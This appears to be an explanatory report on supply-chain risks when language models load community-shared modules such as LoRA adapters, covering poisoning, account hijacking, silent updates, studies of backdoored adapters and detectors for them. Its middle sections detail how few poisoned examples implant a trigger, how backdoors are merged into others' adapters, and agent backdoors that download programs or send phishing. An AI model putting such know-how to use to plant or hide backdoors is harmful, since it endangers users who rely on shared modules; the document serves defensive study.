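# Supply chain risks when language models load community-contributed knowledge modules

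## What knowledge modules are and how a language model loads them

A large language model learns most of what it knows in one expensive training run. Unless someone adds the information, it doesn't know about later events and knows little about subjects that the training text covered thinly. One way to add it is to load a knowledge module, a separately published component that changes what the model knows or does. A module can be a small file of weight changes, a complete smaller model trained on one subject, or a collection of documents. The person who loads a module has usually never met the person who made it. Programmers have long relied on strangers' code libraries in the same way, and they call this chain of dependencies a supply chain.

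*Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a community should work together to fill the gaps in a general-purpose model's knowledge. Each contributor would train a small model on a subject they cared about and upload it to a hub, a public site where anyone can publish models (Hugging Face is the main one). Anyone else could then use it with a general-purpose model, called the base model. To test the idea, the researchers trained 25 of these "cards" themselves, on material ranging from biomedical papers and legal contracts to Reddit posts and Yelp reviews. Each card had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The base model was OpenAI's Codex, which was more than a hundred times larger. Outsiders could use Codex only by sending it text and getting text back, so the cards did not change its parameters. Instead, a card wrote a short passage of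 background, which the system pasted above the user's question.

Small models often write poor text, so the system passed their output through three selectors. The relevance selector turned the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and kept the passages whose vectors were closest in direction to the question's. The brevity selector, a summarising model, shortened the remaining passages. The factuality selector then gave each passage two scores between 0 and 1, one for how faithfully the summary matched the original and one for how well the most supportive Wikipedia text backed it up, and averaged them into a score s. With the default settings, 25 cards wrote 75 passages, of which five passed the relevance selector and three reached the prompt. When the researchers removed the selectors one at a time, removing the factuality selector reduced performance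 the most.

Feng and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in that check. New knowledge may not be in Wikipedia yet, so taking only the best-scoring passages would exclude what a new card is meant to add. The system instead sampled from the k highest-scoring passages, giving each a probability proportional to exp(s). Since s lies between 0 and 1, a perfectly supported passage is at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as a wholly unsupported one in the top k. A true account of last week's drug trial and an invented one could receive similar scores.

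In a second arrangement, the system first asked the base model whether it needed more information. If the answer was yes, the system picked one card by the description its contributor had submitted, such as "biomedical literature", so it relied heavily on contributors to describe their cards accurately.

On questions about 510 races in the 2022 US midterm elections, which took place after Codex's training, adding one card raised the share of exactly right answers from 55.1% to 87.5%. Of the 88 races in which the incumbent did not win again, Codex alone got one right and Codex with the card got 77. A card less than a hundredth of the base model's size had overridden the base model's answers, which is why it matters who made the card. Feng and colleagues warned in their ethics statement that malicious contributors could train cards on disinformation or propaganda and present them as harmless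 subject knowledge. As remedies, they only suggested turning to research on adversarial manipulation and to the hubs' own rules on sharing.

### Adapters

Most people who share modules today share something smaller than a card. An adapter is a file of weight changes for one particular base model, and the usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big tables of numbers that multiply whatever vector comes in. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new material) adjusts every number in every table. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction as the product of two thin matrices:

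h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the incoming vector and h is the outgoing one. W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4096 × 16 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In an example from the *PEFT documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's software library for adapters, the adapter takes up 6.3 megabytes and the full model about 700.

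To use an adapter, software loads it with the base model and adds their outputs at each layer. The user can keep the two separate, which allows quick swapping between tasks, or merge them by computing W₀ + BA once and storing the sum. The merge can be reversed by subtracting BA, but this requires B and A, which someone who downloads only the merged model does not have. The merged weights look like those of any other model and do not show that an adapter was added or identify its file, name or publisher.

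None of this takes much skill. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), switching on LoRA in the PEFT library takes two extra commands. Common programs for serving models to users, such as vLLM and SGLang, also support adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that users often merge and deploy a downloaded adapter after at most a quick sanity check.

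### Specialist models

Like the cards, a specialist model is complete, and the question is how to combine several. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) approached 236 researchers, collected 61 models from them and combined up to 32 at a time using 14 methods from earlier work. Most of those methods are forms of routing, debate or merging.

Routing sends each question to one model. In the simplest version, a general model reads the contributors' descriptions and picks the best fit, so the choice again depends on how contributors describe their own models. A more careful version tests all the candidates on sample questions and trains a separate router to predict which will answer each question best.

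In a debate, every model answers on its own, then revises its answer after receiving the others' answers. After a few rounds, one model writes a summary. A bad contributor's text therefore reaches every other model in the debate, whereas under routing it reaches only the users whose questions went to that contributor's model.

Merging combines the weights themselves. One method, the "greedy soup", ranks the models by test score, starts with the best, and averages in the others in order, keeping each one only if it raises the score. Averaging makes sense only between models of the same shape. The contributed models had different shapes, so the researchers used distillation. They trained copies of a single 7-billion-parameter model, each to imitate one contributor's model, and merged the copies. Any security checks a user ran on a contributor's original file were therefore not run on the file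 that goes into the merge.

Routing did not scale well in these tests, and some routers got worse as the pool grew. The three methods that performed best with 32 models all then trained the participating models together. If that result holds up, builders seeking better performance will move towards the arrangements in which a single contributor can influence the most answers.

### Retrieval corpora

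A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that a system uses without changing any weights. Software first splits the documents into passages, uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector in the same way and searches the index for the nearest passages. Some systems match words instead, or do both. The software then places the best few passages in the prompt, next to the question, and the language model generates its answer from that prompt.

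The last step is the same as in Knowledge Card, except that the passage comes from a document rather than a small model's output. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023, with Wikipedia as the only source for both. On a misinformation detection test, the best Knowledge Card setup scored 90.0% and a strong retrieval system scored 78.8%. Both systems are now old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Feng and colleagues also thought corpora were harder to share than models.

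A corpus is much easier to inspect than a matrix of weights because people can read it. A pharmacist can open a suspicious document and see that the dose in it is wrong, but could not spot that error by looking at weights. This advantage shrinks as the corpus grows, since nobody reads ten million passages. A corpus is also the easiest kind of module to change, because an edited document takes effect as soon as the index includes it, without any training.

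### The files around a module

A module usually consists of several files. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists three for an adapter: the weights, a configuration file and a model card, which describes the adapter to human readers. Complete models have more files, and the files differ a good deal in what they can do to the computer that opens them.

| File | What it is for | Data or code |
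|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors format | The numbers themselves | Data |
| Weights in pickle format (often ending in .bin) | The same numbers | Can run code on loading |
| Configuration | Settings, and the name of the base model | Data |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units the model works with | Mostly data |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | A small program that runs before every reply |
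| Loader code | Builds the model in memory | Code |
| Model card | Description for people | Text, not needed for loading |
| Documents in a corpus | Material to search | Data that ends up in the prompt |

Pickle is a general Python format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file runs instructions inside it, and those instructions can start any program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load such files only from people they trust. The safetensors format prevents this problem by storing only numbers and their labels, and the PEFT library now uses it by default. But *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2025, still described pickle's use as pervasive.

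Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the chat template is a short script in a language called Jinja. GGUF, the usual file format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template inside the model file. Other formats usually keep it in its own file or in the tokenizer's configuration. Some programs run the template in a restricted engine that prevents it from reaching the operating system, but it can still add words to the prompt without the user seeing them.

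An adapter works properly only with the base model weights it was trained on, but its configuration may not identify them exactly. The configuration names the base model and has a field for the exact revision, but that field is empty in both of Hugging Face's examples. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 public adapters from search results for two families of base model and checked each against the base model searched for. Six passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base model, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they had almost no effect. Many of the mismatched adapters may work well on the right base model, so the figure is evidence of confusion rather than malice. Still, users who can't tell whether an adapter fits their model are poorly placed to judge its safety.

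A safetensors adapter contains data rather than code, so it cannot install a virus when it loads, but it can still change everything the model writes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about adapters that leave the base weights untouched. A scanner that looks for dangerous code will therefore pass an adapter that makes the model give harmful advice.

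### Poisoning, hijacking and silent updates

In a hypothetical example, a hospital pharmacist trains an adapter on dosing guidelines and publishes it as DoseHelper, and a clinic loads it to answer staff questions.

Suppose first that the pharmacist gathered some of the training examples from the web, where someone had planted false ones that give too high a dose limit for one blood thinner. This is called poisoning, which means that harmful content gets into a module before or while it is made. The published module is bad even though the pharmacist is honest, the account is secure, and the clinic receives exactly the file the pharmacist meant to publish. If the module gives the wrong dose only when a question contains a particular phrase, it has a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. Ordinary test questions will probably not reveal the backdoor.

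Even if DoseHelper was trained on clean data, earned a good reputation and remains sound, an attacker could steal the pharmacist's password, take over the account name after the pharmacist gives it up, or publish a lookalike called Dose-Helper. These are forms of hijacking, which means gaining the trust people place in a name, account or platform by taking it over or imitating it.

A silent update can cause harm even when nobody intends it. The clinic tested DoseHelper in January, and its software fetches whatever file the name points to each time the server restarts. In March the pharmacist retrains the adapter on newer guidelines and uploads it under the old name, and the answers about children's doses get worse. After the next restart, the clinic is running the new adapter but still relying on its test of the old one.

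An attacker could do all three at once by using a stolen account to publish a poisoned file under a trusted name. The distinction between the terms still matters because the problems need different fixes. Cleaner training data would not prevent the account theft, nor would a stronger password remove the planted examples.

### The basic defences

Software developers have tools for some of this already, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends bringing most of them over to models.

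A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The clinic can compare hashes to check whether today's DoseHelper is the same file it tested in January. It can also pin DoseHelper, which means setting its software to load only the file with the January hash. Pinning prevents silent updates, but until someone at the clinic changes the pinned version, the server will keep loading the January file even if it was bad, and won't receive the pharmacist's corrections.

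A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity approved a certain file. The clinic can use it to check who approved the adapter. Dose-Helper with a hyphen would fail this check, and so would a file from the password thief, unless the thief also had the signing key. The check would not catch planted data that an honest pharmacist had unknowingly trained on, because the pharmacist would sign the result in good faith.

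Provenance is a record of a file's sources, who or what built it, and how. It is the only one of these tools that could lead the clinic back to the planted examples, because it can list the training data. How much to trust the record depends on who wrote it. A reproducible build gives the same bytes whenever anyone repeats it from the same source, so an outsider can check whether the published file came from the stated source. For an adapter, that would mean repeating the training run and getting identical numbers.

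None of the five can establish that the dose is right. A good provenance record for an adapter leads back to many training examples and a matrix, so somebody still has to test what the adapter does. For ordinary software, such a record leads back to source code, which a reviewer can at least read.

### How much sharing goes on

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The counter on Hugging Face's model page showed 2,977,069 in mid-June, so the total grew by roughly 1,800 a day. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) also gives 13 million users and over 500,000 public datasets for 2025, though these include datasets that most people would not call retrieval corpora, such as recordings of a robot's motion.

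Nobody seems to publish an exact count of adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRAs on the hub at "hundreds of thousands". A table on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, groups derived models by the maker of their base model, and the top 20 makers account for about 225,700 adapters. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, accounts for 94,320 of them. At least 50,000 or so of the 225,700 are built on models from makers known mainly for image generation, so the number for language models is lower.

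Community-contributed adapters vary widely in quality. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs* collected adapters for one popular base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. It excluded those with no licence information or no safetensors file, those of unusual design, and a few whose weights had the wrong shape or contained impossible values, which left 958.

Downloads are concentrated in a small share of repositories. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads and that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. (The spring report put that last share at only about half, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.) A module on a narrow medical subject will most likely have few downloads, so few other users will have had the chance to notice a fault. *Security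 in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that users can download and run adapters without any institutional review.

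## Experiments with poisoned adapters

Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests whether an adapter, which has few parameters, can hold a backdoor as well as its intended task. Lelle trained dozens of adapters on data containing different amounts of poison.

Lelle's adapters all turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, into a filter that labels each message as a prompt injection or as benign. A prompt injection is a message meant to make a language model disregard its instructions, and developers often put a filter in front of their model to catch such messages. The clean training set had 546 messages. Lelle added injections that contained a trigger phrase and were mislabeled as benign. If the model learned this backdoor, anyone who knew the phrase could get an injection past the filter.

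### How few bad examples are enough

The test set had 116 messages, 60 of them injections. Clean accuracy was the share of the 116 messages that the filter labelled correctly when the trigger was absent. Attack success was the share of the 60 injections that the filter let through when the trigger was present.

In the first round, Lelle trained one adapter for each amount of poison. With up to ten poisoned examples, attack success never rose above one injection in 60, the same rate as for the unpoisoned adapter. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, attack success was 100%. Clean accuracy was 95.7% for both this adapter and the unpoisoned one.

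A second round of 30 adapters covered the gap, with three trained at each count from 15 to 24 examples. Average attack success rose from 31% at 15 examples to 56% at 19 and 94% at 24, but not steadily. It reached 79% at 21 and fell to 69% at 22, where the three runs also differed most from one another. Lelle concluded that some examples are more effective than others at implanting the backdoor. That may be right, but each run also had different starting weights and a different training order, and the experiment didn't isolate these causes. With only 60 test injections, chance alone can easily move a result near 50% by six points.

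A further test may help explain why the transition is so narrow. Lelle tried phrases similar to the trigger that the adapter had not seen in training. With 20 poisoned examples, these phrases worked about half as often as the trigger (26% against 53%). With 25, they worked almost as often (92% against 100%). Lelle tentatively suggests that the adapter at first roughly memorises the phrase, then with a few more examples comes to rely on one distinctive token in it. A token is one of the short pieces into which a model splits text. A rule about one token is simpler than a rule about a whole phrase, and it fires more reliably.

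The attacker can't choose that token. When Lelle trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data, the ordinary word that opened the phrase became the trigger. In the two runs where the attack worked well, the filter let through 84% and 90% of injections that began with that word, compared with 6% and 10% of those that began differently. Such a backdoor would be much harder to keep secret, since people would trigger it by accident.

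A larger base model made the attack easier. The table compares the original 1.5-billion-parameter model with Qwen 2.5 7B, which has about five times as many parameters.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5B: attack success | 1.5B: clean accuracy | 7B: attack success | 7B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 97% | 26% | 98% |
| 10 | 2% | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| 15 | 31% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 20 | 73% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
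| 25 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 97% |

Some of these figures are averages of three runs (those for 15 and 20 examples on the smaller model, and for 5, 10 and 15 on the larger), and the others come from single runs. The smaller model needed 23 poisoned examples to get past 90%, and the larger one needed 15. The paper's list of contributions gives 58% attack success for the larger model at five examples, but that was the best of three runs, and the other two gave 3% and 15%.

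The transition also depended on the adapter's rank, which was 16 in all the experiments above. With 25 poisoned examples, attack success averaged only 53% at rank 8, which halves the adapter's size, and 100% at rank 32. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the smaller adapter could still learn the task but had less capacity for the backdoor. A low rank is little use as a defence, because the publisher picks the rank and can choose a higher one or add more poisoned examples. The trigger's wording also affected attack success, which averaged 79% at 25 examples for a longer phrase built from common words.

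### Why a good test score misses a backdoor

If no question in a test contains the trigger, the backdoor never runs and doesn't affect the score. Lelle's unpoisoned adapter and the adapter with 25 poisoned examples each labelled 111 of the 116 test messages correctly. The adapter with 50 poisoned examples labelled 110 correctly, so nobody could identify the poisoned adapters from these scores.

More generally, if a share q of the test questions contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower the score by at most q. On a public benchmark, q is almost certainly zero. Adding more questions doesn't help much. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary questions, a clinic that tests DoseHelper on 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it, and even then it sees one wrong answer among several others.

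The adapter's score on clean inputs stays high because its training data includes clean examples as well as poisoned ones. Training rewards the adapter for getting both right, and the two rarely conflict because only the poisoned examples contain the trigger. Finding the backdoor requires tests designed for that purpose. Lelle built some, with mixed results across base models.

### Hiding a backdoor in a useful adapter

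*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that adapters differ from whole models because people try them for what they add, such as better medical answers or a particular character for role-play. This answers an old objection to research of this kind, that nobody has reason to download a stranger's model when well-known companies give away tested ones. An attacker who wants downloads must therefore offer something useful, but users want thousands of different things, and training a separate poisoned adapter for each would take a lot of work.

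Liu and colleagues tested whether the attacker could train one adapter containing only the backdoor, then merge it, without further training, into useful adapters that other people had published. They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten tasks: eight sets of commonsense questions, one set of medical exam questions and one set of short programming problems. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, give hostile replies, or refuse to answer.

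The next table has the results for the merging method they recommend. The Llama experiments used several separate triggers and the Mistral experiments used a combined one, so the results for the two base models are not strictly comparable.

| Base model | Task | Accuracy, useful adapter alone | Accuracy after merging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
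| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Commonsense | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

The backdoor lowered the adapter's scores on the commonsense and medical questions by less than three points. Llama without an adapter scored 70.4% on the commonsense questions, so someone who loaded the poisoned adapter would still see a 14-point gain and have good reason to keep it.

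On programming tasks, however, the merged adapters lost more than a fifth of their correct answers. A user who had both the original and the poisoned copy would probably notice the drop, but most users would have only one of them. *JailbreakLoRA* (2026) describes the same difficulty, which arises because the attack and the useful tasks are largely unrelated and interfere with each other when one adapter has to handle them all.

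Whether the attack survived merging also depended on the method Liu and colleagues used. With the simplest method, attack success on Llama's commonsense tasks averaged 55%, and they needed a more specialised one to reach 96%. Training a new adapter on a mixture of task data and poison did better still, with 87.4% accuracy and 99.7% attack success, but it requires the task data and a new training run for every adapter, which is the work the attacker hopes to avoid.

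Attack papers usually report on attacks that their authors have tuned, so independent replications are useful. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Wenjuan Li and colleagues used a simpler version of the merge on two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, to test a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by at most one point. The Qwen model refused 98% to 99% of the harmful test requests before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards.

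Attack success on Llama was similarly high, at 95% to 96%, but this is almost no evidence that the backdoor worked, because the unmodified model refused at most 2% of the same requests. For Qwen, Li and colleagues did not report how often the merged model refused harmful requests without the trigger, so part of the drop in refusals could be general rather than specific to the trigger. A general drop is also bad for users but easier to spot than a backdoor.

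### Wrong drugs and malicious downloads

*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2025) examines more serious harms than a wrong label on a message. Its experiments used Llama models of up to 33 billion parameters and ChatGLM2, a Chinese-English model. They tested whether an adapter could make a model spread misinformation chosen by the attacker, or make an agent, meaning a model that can run commands on a computer, misuse its tools.

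The misinformation test closely resembles the DoseHelper example. It used medical adapters for ChatGLM2 trained on data that was 1% poisoned (100 examples). When a question contained the trigger, the model recommended the attacker's chosen drug more than 92.5% of the time. In another test, on a 13-billion-parameter model, poisoning 5% of the data raised the chance of the attacker's keywords appearing from about 50% to nearly 100%.

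These figures help show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. Lelle's experiment can't distinguish the two because Lelle kept the clean training set at 546 messages throughout, so about 25 examples always made up about 4% of the data. If the share determined success, an attacker would need some 400 examples in a training set of 10,000. Dong and colleagues needed 100 or fewer for a success rate above 90%. The tasks and models differ too much to settle the point, but a large training set isn't necessarily safe just because the bad examples would be a tiny fraction of it.

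In the agent tests, the user gave what looked like a normal instruction, and the poisoned model used its tools to download a program or send a targeted phishing message. The download attack, which Dong and colleagues tested with a harmless script in place of malware, succeeded up to 86% of the time. An adapter that contains only numbers can therefore still lead to malicious code on a computer if the user has connected the model to tools. A safe file format can't prevent this, because the model issues the download command.

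The poisoned adapters also scored as well as clean ones for truthfulness, and both human judges and GPT-4 rated their answers as comparable or better. One of the two methods started from existing popular adapters, as LoRATK later did. Liu and colleagues compared that method with LoRATK, their own, and found it weaker on Llama, where its accuracy on the commonsense tasks fell to 80.9%. The two were close on Mistral, and the older method kept almost four points more accuracy on programming. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the methods tied on one task and LoRATK led by 15 points on the other. An attacker would probably have to try both methods and keep whichever worked, which would not be hard.

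### Backdooring somebody else's adapter

Poisoning an adapter normally requires training data that fits its task, which an attacker who copies a stranger's adapter may not have. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, used the adapter's own answers instead. They trained a poisoned version and combined it with the original, keeping the parts most important to the normal task.

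They tested the method on six adapters that other people had published, which makes this the most realistic of these studies in that respect. The six classified text, chatted, answered medical questions, masked personal information, wrote satirical news in Russian, and turned plain questions into database queries. Attack success was comparable to that of earlier methods, but the rate of false triggering, when the backdoor fires without the trigger, was 50% to 70% lower on the first four adapters. Fewer accidental firings give users fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

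Chen and colleagues justify their approach with a survey of public adapters. They report that in about 89% of cases, the publisher had either not released the training data or had trained on public datasets. This figure is a poor measure of how often data is unavailable, because it counts unreleased and public data together, but their result doesn't depend on it. If an attacker can do without the data, the pharmacist can't protect DoseHelper by keeping its training examples private, and doing so would mostly hinder honest reviewers.

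A stranger could also exploit the good reputation of the pharmacist's sound adapter by adding a backdoor to a copy and publishing it as an improved edition. The copy would answer ordinary questions almost exactly as the original does, so comparing the two on such questions would seem to confirm that the copy is safe. Comparing hashes would show that the files differ, but an honest improvement would also change the hash.

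### Adapters that do harm only together

Researchers reported in March 2026 that adapters which look harmless singly can do harm when someone combines them.

A hub that reviews uploads one at a time can miss this risk, because adapters that each pass a good review could still be dangerous in combination. Reviewing every combination would be impractical. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs* collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, which make 458,403 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or the different weights a user can give each adapter. It makes more sense for the person combining the adapters to test them, because they have only one combination to check. They would have to repeat the test whenever they add or replace an adapter.

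### How far the results carry

These experiments used small models. Lelle tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion, and the largest that Dong and colleagues tested was a 2023 model with 33 billion. Lelle's comparison suggests that larger models are easier to poison, but it covers only two sizes from one family. Li and colleagues repeated several other attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found no steady trend with size.

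Their repeat experiments also show that an attack's success rate can be far lower than the published one. A method that edits a model's weights directly had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a model from 2019. On three newer models, each tested on two tasks, its success rate never exceeded 40% and was below 2% in three of the six cases. A backdoor that had spread from one language to others more than 90% of the time in the original study did not spread at all in the repeat.

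In the case closest to adapters, Li and colleagues could not implant a backdoor for agents in their small models with LoRA and had to retrain all the weights. Even then, with poison making up about a sixth of the training data, the backdoor worked 0% and 15% of the time on two Qwen models and 90% of the time on the smallest Llama. Teaching a model to write a whole malicious command is harder than changing a one-word answer, which is all Lelle's filter had to do, and 25 examples may be far too few for it. A failed repeat on a smaller model is a good reason not to treat 25 examples as a universal figure, though it doesn't prove that the original attack was weak.

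All four studies gave the attacker control of the training. This fits an attacker who publishes the adapter, since a publisher can try various settings, measure the backdoor and upload only the adapter that works. It fits less well when an honest pharmacist gathers poisoned examples from the web. Whoever planted them can't know how many the pharmacist will collect or what rank the adapter will have, and can't test the adapter before its release. Lelle's counts still partly apply, because they came from varying the data under fixed and fairly ordinary training settings. But if the attacker hoped the pharmacist would collect 25 examples and only 17 were collected, the backdoor would have worked about 40% of the time on the smaller model.

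Merging is also less reliable with adapters from a hub than in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues merged adapters that they knew fit the base model, but many adapters returned by a hub search do not. *Audit Before You Merge* found that including the unsuitable ones inflated the measured interference between adapters by about ten percentage points. An attacker who merged a backdoor into every adapter a search returned would produce many that nobody would want to keep.

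The number of users harmed by a poisoned adapter is roughly the number who load it, times the share of them whose questions contain the trigger, times the attack success rate. In these experiments, the researchers measured only the attack success rate and assumed the other two.

The middle term varies widely with the kind of attack. Against Lelle's filter, the attacker types the trigger, so it will appear whenever the attacker can send the system a message. Outsiders can't send messages to a clinic's internal assistant, so an attacker would need a trigger that staff type on their own, like the common medical phrases that Dong and colleagues had in mind. But someone would notice the bad answers sooner if the phrase were more common.

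Downloads go mostly to a small share of repositories, so most poisoned uploads would probably reach few people unless the attacker promoted them or hijacked a popular name. Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their findings and, on its advice, searched a platform for vulnerability reports, where they found none about poisoned adapters. This is mildly reassuring at best, because poisoned adapters pass the tests most users run.

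## Tests of methods for detecting poisoned adapters

A backdoor doesn't affect an ordinary test score, so researchers have built tests for the backdoor itself. Weight inspection computes statistics from the adapter's weights without running the model. It is fast and requires no guess about the trigger, but it works only if poisoned adapters share some feature that clean ones lack. Behavioural probing runs the adapter on inputs chosen to set off a backdoor. It measures the bad behaviour directly, but only if one of the inputs is close enough to the trigger.

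### Statistics of the weights

An adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix. This update can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. An update of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, measures the update's overall size. The largest singular value divided by the sum of them all measures its concentration. For example, a rank-4 update with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 10/13, or 0.77, while one with values of 4, 3, 3 and 3 has a concentration of 4/13, or 0.31. A backdoor is a simple rule, so it might add one strong direction and make a poisoned adapter's update more concentrated, like the first example.

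In February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues tested this idea in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They took one late layer of the model and computed five statistics for each of its four attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. A logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, then classified each adapter from these 20 numbers. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 more of each, all of which it classified correctly.

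The poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as the calibration set, so the result shows that the detector identifies new examples of the kinds of attack it was calibrated on. The most informative statistic differed between base models, and each base model needed its own detector.

Lelle's adapters fit the theory less well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measures of size worked well, but measures of concentration were close to useless. One possible reason is that Lelle's backdoor only had to flip a one-word label that the adapter could already produce, which may not require a new direction.

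### Attacks the detector has not seen

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) has the largest test collection, with 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters covering seven base models and several kinds of attack. Its detector is a small neural network that takes in the full updates to two attention matrices in every layer, rather than a summary of them. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, that means over a billion numbers per adapter. The detector's accuracy was between 98% and 100% on attacks of the kind it had trained on. An older detector was 51% accurate on adapters for following general instructions, about the same as chance.

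Sun and colleagues then trained the detector on one attack and tested it on others. Each of the four attacks used a different kind of trigger: a fixed sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure, or a distinctive writing style. Accuracy was exactly 50% in six of the 12 pairings of training and test attacks, and above 65% in only one.

Accuracy depends on the detector's cut-off between clean and poisoned adapters, so researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean adapters above poisoned ones. In one of the pairings with 50% accuracy, the AUROC was 0.85. The detector had ranked the adapters fairly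 well, but the cut-off it had learned from the known attack was wrong for the unknown one, and someone checking a stranger's adapter would have no way of knowing how to correct it.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, August 2026) focuses mainly on unknown attacks. Its detector computes 16 statistics for each attention head (a section of an attention matrix that works separately from the rest) in every layer, and classifies adapters by logistic regression. The table gives the detector's AUROC on the same four attacks, using adapters from Sun and colleagues' collection that sort news stories by topic.

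| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
| Rare words | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Sentence structure | 0.880 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Writing style | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

Scores on known attacks were almost perfect, but seven of the 12 scores on unknown attacks were below 0.9. The lowest was 0.601, which means that, given one poisoned and one clean adapter chosen at random, the detector would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious about 60% of the time. Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a five-statistic version of the February detector, which averaged 0.48 on unknown attacks, no better than guessing. The 20-statistic version could perform differently.

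Training on several attacks helps a detector recognize an unfamiliar one. Z-PEFT, trained on three of the four attacks and tested on the fourth, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. PEFTGuard scored 0.80 to 0.88 in the same test, but Pitzalis and colleagues had stopped its training after 24 hours. Sun and colleagues had reported 0.92 to 0.99 for PEFTGuard after training it on three attacks without that limit and with some extra techniques. Z-PEFT has a clearer advantage in training time and storage. It finished training in about half an hour, and its statistics for 850 adapters took up 164 megabytes, compared with more than three terabytes for the full updates.

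Pitzalis and colleagues also trained a single detector on a broad mixture of tasks, attacks and adapter types. But its AUROC was only 0.64 on an attack left out of the mixture, one that made a general assistant produce toxic text.

The type of adapter can affect detection more than the type of attack does. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. When trained only on other types of adapter, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters and PEFTGuard had an AUROC of 0.00, which means PEFTGuard scored every poisoned AdaLoRA adapter as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing PEFTGuard's scores would work well here, but a user would need labelled examples to know to do so.

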